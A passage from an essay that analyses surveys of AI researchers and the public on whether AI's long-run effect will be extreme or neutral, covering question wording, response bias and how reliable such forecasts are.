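| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% |

Even on an assumption that favours the thesis that AI's effect will be extreme, researchers gave a neutral outcome about a one-in-five chance. On average, they gave the two extreme answers a combined 32% and the three middle answers 68%.

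Some of the fifth that researchers gave to a neutral outcome may come from the number of answers offered. A person with no opinion who split the probability evenly among five answers would give each 20%. With three answers (good, neutral and bad), the same person would give neutral 33%. The low medians for the two extremes show that most researchers didn't split evenly, but the number of options could still have influenced them.

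The mean and median forecasts are almost the same for a neutral effect but differ a lot for the extremes. Suppose five researchers put the chance of an extremely good effect at 0%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 70%. The median is 10% and the mean is 23%, as in the real survey, because the two optimists raise the mean without affecting the median. Going by the medians, the typical researcher thinks both extremes are unlikely, but the average probability given to the two together is almost one in three. Both summaries are accurate, but the medians add up to only 75%, so they can't be one person's forecast.

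Few of these researchers were confident about whether AI's effect would be good or bad. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

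The average answer therefore doesn't settle whether the expected effect is good. If an extremely good effect scores +100, a good one +10, a bad one −10 and an extremely bad one −100, the mean answers give a total of 23 + 2.9 − 1.8 − 9, or about +15. The total turns negative if the worst outcome counts for more than about 2.7 times as much as the best, and many people would say that extinction does.

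The researchers also didn't say whether they thought a neutral outcome would mean that large gains and harms cancelled or that very little happened. Small effects seem unlikely if machines can do everything better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts asked a random subset of the researchers how likely it was that such machines would make technology improve dramatically faster, for example ten times as fast, within thirty years, and the median answer was 80%. The remaining 20% chance of no such speed-up is just large enough to account for the whole 20% chance of a neutral outcome, so the survey results are consistent with either kind of neutrality.

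In a 2019 survey that used the same five answers, the median chance of a neutral effect was 16%, according to Grace and colleagues. The median chance of an extremely good effect has changed more noticeably, falling from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and 2023, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed at 5%.

### Who answered, and how wording changed the answers

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 20% response rate for the 2019 survey, but 373 people answered its question about long-run impact. A low response rate biases the results most when people's opinions affect whether they reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, explains that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", not risk. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had hardly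 thought about the social effects of very capable machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as everyone else.

Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average researcher to reply, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Correcting for this would change little, because women are only about a tenth of the field. If women gave a neutral outcome a probability 10 percentage points higher than men did, the mean would rise by about a third of a point had women replied at the average rate. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and they tended to expect powerful AI sooner and to think extinction more likely.

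The question's wording had much larger effects on the forecasts. AI Impacts asked some researchers when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and asked others how likely it was to be feasible in certain years. The first group's answers implied a wait of 17 years, and the second group's implied 34. The combined forecast was 2047. When the question was about machines that could do every *occupation* instead of every *task*, the forecast was 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation.

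Researchers who were asked directly for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a mean of 16.2%. Others, who were asked about the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, gave 19.4%, even though this is a special case of the first event and so can't be more likely. The 16.2% is also almost double the 9% that "extremely bad" received as one of five answers, although that answer should include extinction. If wording can nearly double the figure for one extreme, the 21% for neutrality is only a rough estimate.

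AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, 10% of the 19,874 people invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers after removing people it had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to find people to invite.

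Between 2023 and 2024, the mean answer to the direct question about extinction rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, but the median doubled from 5% to 10%. Most people give round numbers, so the median can jump when a few of them change their minds. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the direct question put the chance at 10% or more. In 2024, 51% of those who answered any of the question's three versions did. This shift of about four people in a hundred was enough to double the median.

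The choice of whom to ask can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median between 40% and 60% for the audience at a public event at Harvard, who answered a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' direct question before the speakers began. They had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so they are a poor guide to what other people think. In a 2022 study, the median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, a narrower outcome, was 0.38% among forecasters with strong records and 3% among AI experts.

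### How large, whether good or bad

Surveys about only the size of AI's effect test small-effect neutrality more directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of AI experts, the median member expected AI to resemble a "technology of the century" by 2040, in the same class as electricity. Few people would call electricity a small change, so the typical panellist rejects small-effect neutrality. This forecast is compatible with a very good effect, a very bad one, or large effects that cancel out.

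Portfolio reports that members of the public forecast slower AI progress than the panel did on 71% of questions. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. Yet in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. The public's pessimism therefore probably doesn't come from expecting more powerful AI than the experts do.

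*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found a similar gap at a lower level, with 33% of AI practitioners and 10% of the public taking a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In both results, the people without a favourable view include those who expect a neutral effect or don't know, as well as those who expect harm.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% on average and cut employment by 0.7%. That productivity gain is several times Acemoglu's yearly estimate, but still modest.

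Employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%, while executives expected it to reduce employment. The average of the two forecasts is −0.1%, which could be mistaken for agreement that the effect will be neutral.

### "Equally good and bad" and "no difference"

University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024 and offered a different middle answer, that benefits and risks are roughly equal. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 33% chose it, while 54% saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw more risks. This answer is closer to offsetting neutrality than AI Impacts' neutral answer is, but a risk is only a possible harm. Someone who sees a 90% chance of a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of a loss of 90 could call benefits and risks equal, even though neither outcome is near zero.

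The response rate for that survey was only 4%, according to AI Impacts, which runs a rival survey and considers its own methods better. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that of 103 researchers polled by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, 48.5% expected a good long-term effect and 29.1% a bad one. The remaining 22.4% covers every other answer, including "don't know", and would have a margin of error of about eight points even if the sample were random.

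American polls from 2026 show that offering a middle answer can substantially change the results. In a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% chose bad and 42% chose good, leaving almost nobody in between. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's poll offered the answer that the effects would be equally positive and negative, and 32% chose it, while 42% chose negative and 17% chose positive. The public looks closely divided in the first poll, but in the second, negative answers outnumber positive ones by more than two to one.

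Both results could come from the same population. If a pollster made Annenberg's remaining 41% choose a side, and 25 points went to good and 15 to bad, the totals would be 42% good and 57% bad. The polls used different samples and questions, so this is only an illustration of how a forced choice can hide a large group who see both sides and lean slightly towards optimism.

Fox News asked about people's own lives, and 43% said that AI made no difference. This is a personal version of small-effect neutrality, whereas Annenberg's 32% meant something closer to offsetting neutrality. Counting both groups as "neutral" would combine people who see hardly any effect with people who see large ones. The answers also concern different things. If AI put one worker in ten out of a job and didn't affect the others, nine in ten could truthfully say that it made no difference to them, but the country would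 still be worse off.

People who say AI makes no difference may also expect that to change. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which only 16% of Americans expected AI never to affect them significantly. Another 18% said it already heavily influenced their daily routine, and 45% expected it to do so within five years.

In the same poll, people had to choose between two statements about meaning in life. Sixty-four percent chose the one that described AI "replacing human beings in most tasks" and undermining people's sense of purpose. The other 36% chose the one that described AI freeing people from most *routine* tasks and helping them find greater purpose. The poll offered no option for people who expected AI to take over most tasks, routine or not, and make people happier, or for those who expected purpose to stay about the same.

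### How much expectations are worth as evidence

Forecasts of AI's abilities have a mixed record. In the four AI Impacts surveys, the forecast year for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2061, then 2060, 2047 and 2042. If forecasters use their information well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their revisions. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four, so the pattern is weak evidence of bias. The size of the change is more striking, since the expected wait fell by 27 years over an eight-year period.

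Older forecasts give more reason for doubt. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Experts' predictions were hard to distinguish from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. The latest AI Impacts survey's forecast of 18 years falls in the same range.

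Researchers have revised their forecasts of when AI will be able to do particular tasks in both directions. Grace and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks in both and later for the other 11. Yet 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts first asked about in 2016 had later expected dates in the newer surveys. A task's old and new dates can't both be right, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists was far too bold.

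All of these forecasts concern what AI can do. Nobody has a track record of predicting whether very capable AI is good for humanity in the long run, because neither such AI nor its long-run effects exist yet. Skill at building AI may not help much with a question that also depends on politics, economics and ethics. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and Grace writes in the FAQ that there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable". Only about 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so many answers may be first impressions.

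Expectations are better evidence about the state of the argument than about what AI will do. If the case for the extremes thesis were plainly sound, researchers who understood AI and accepted the assumption most favourable to the thesis should have given the middle answers very little probability, but they gave them about two-thirds. A defender can reply that most of these researchers have never studied the case. That may be true, but the defender then can't cite their 9% for an extremely bad outcome as expert support. The researchers' answers don't support certainty that AI will be neutral either, since they gave that outcome only a fifth.

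Public expectations can also change what happens. If voters who expect AI to cause harm persuade a government to pass a law that prevents it, their forecast will be wrong partly because they made it.
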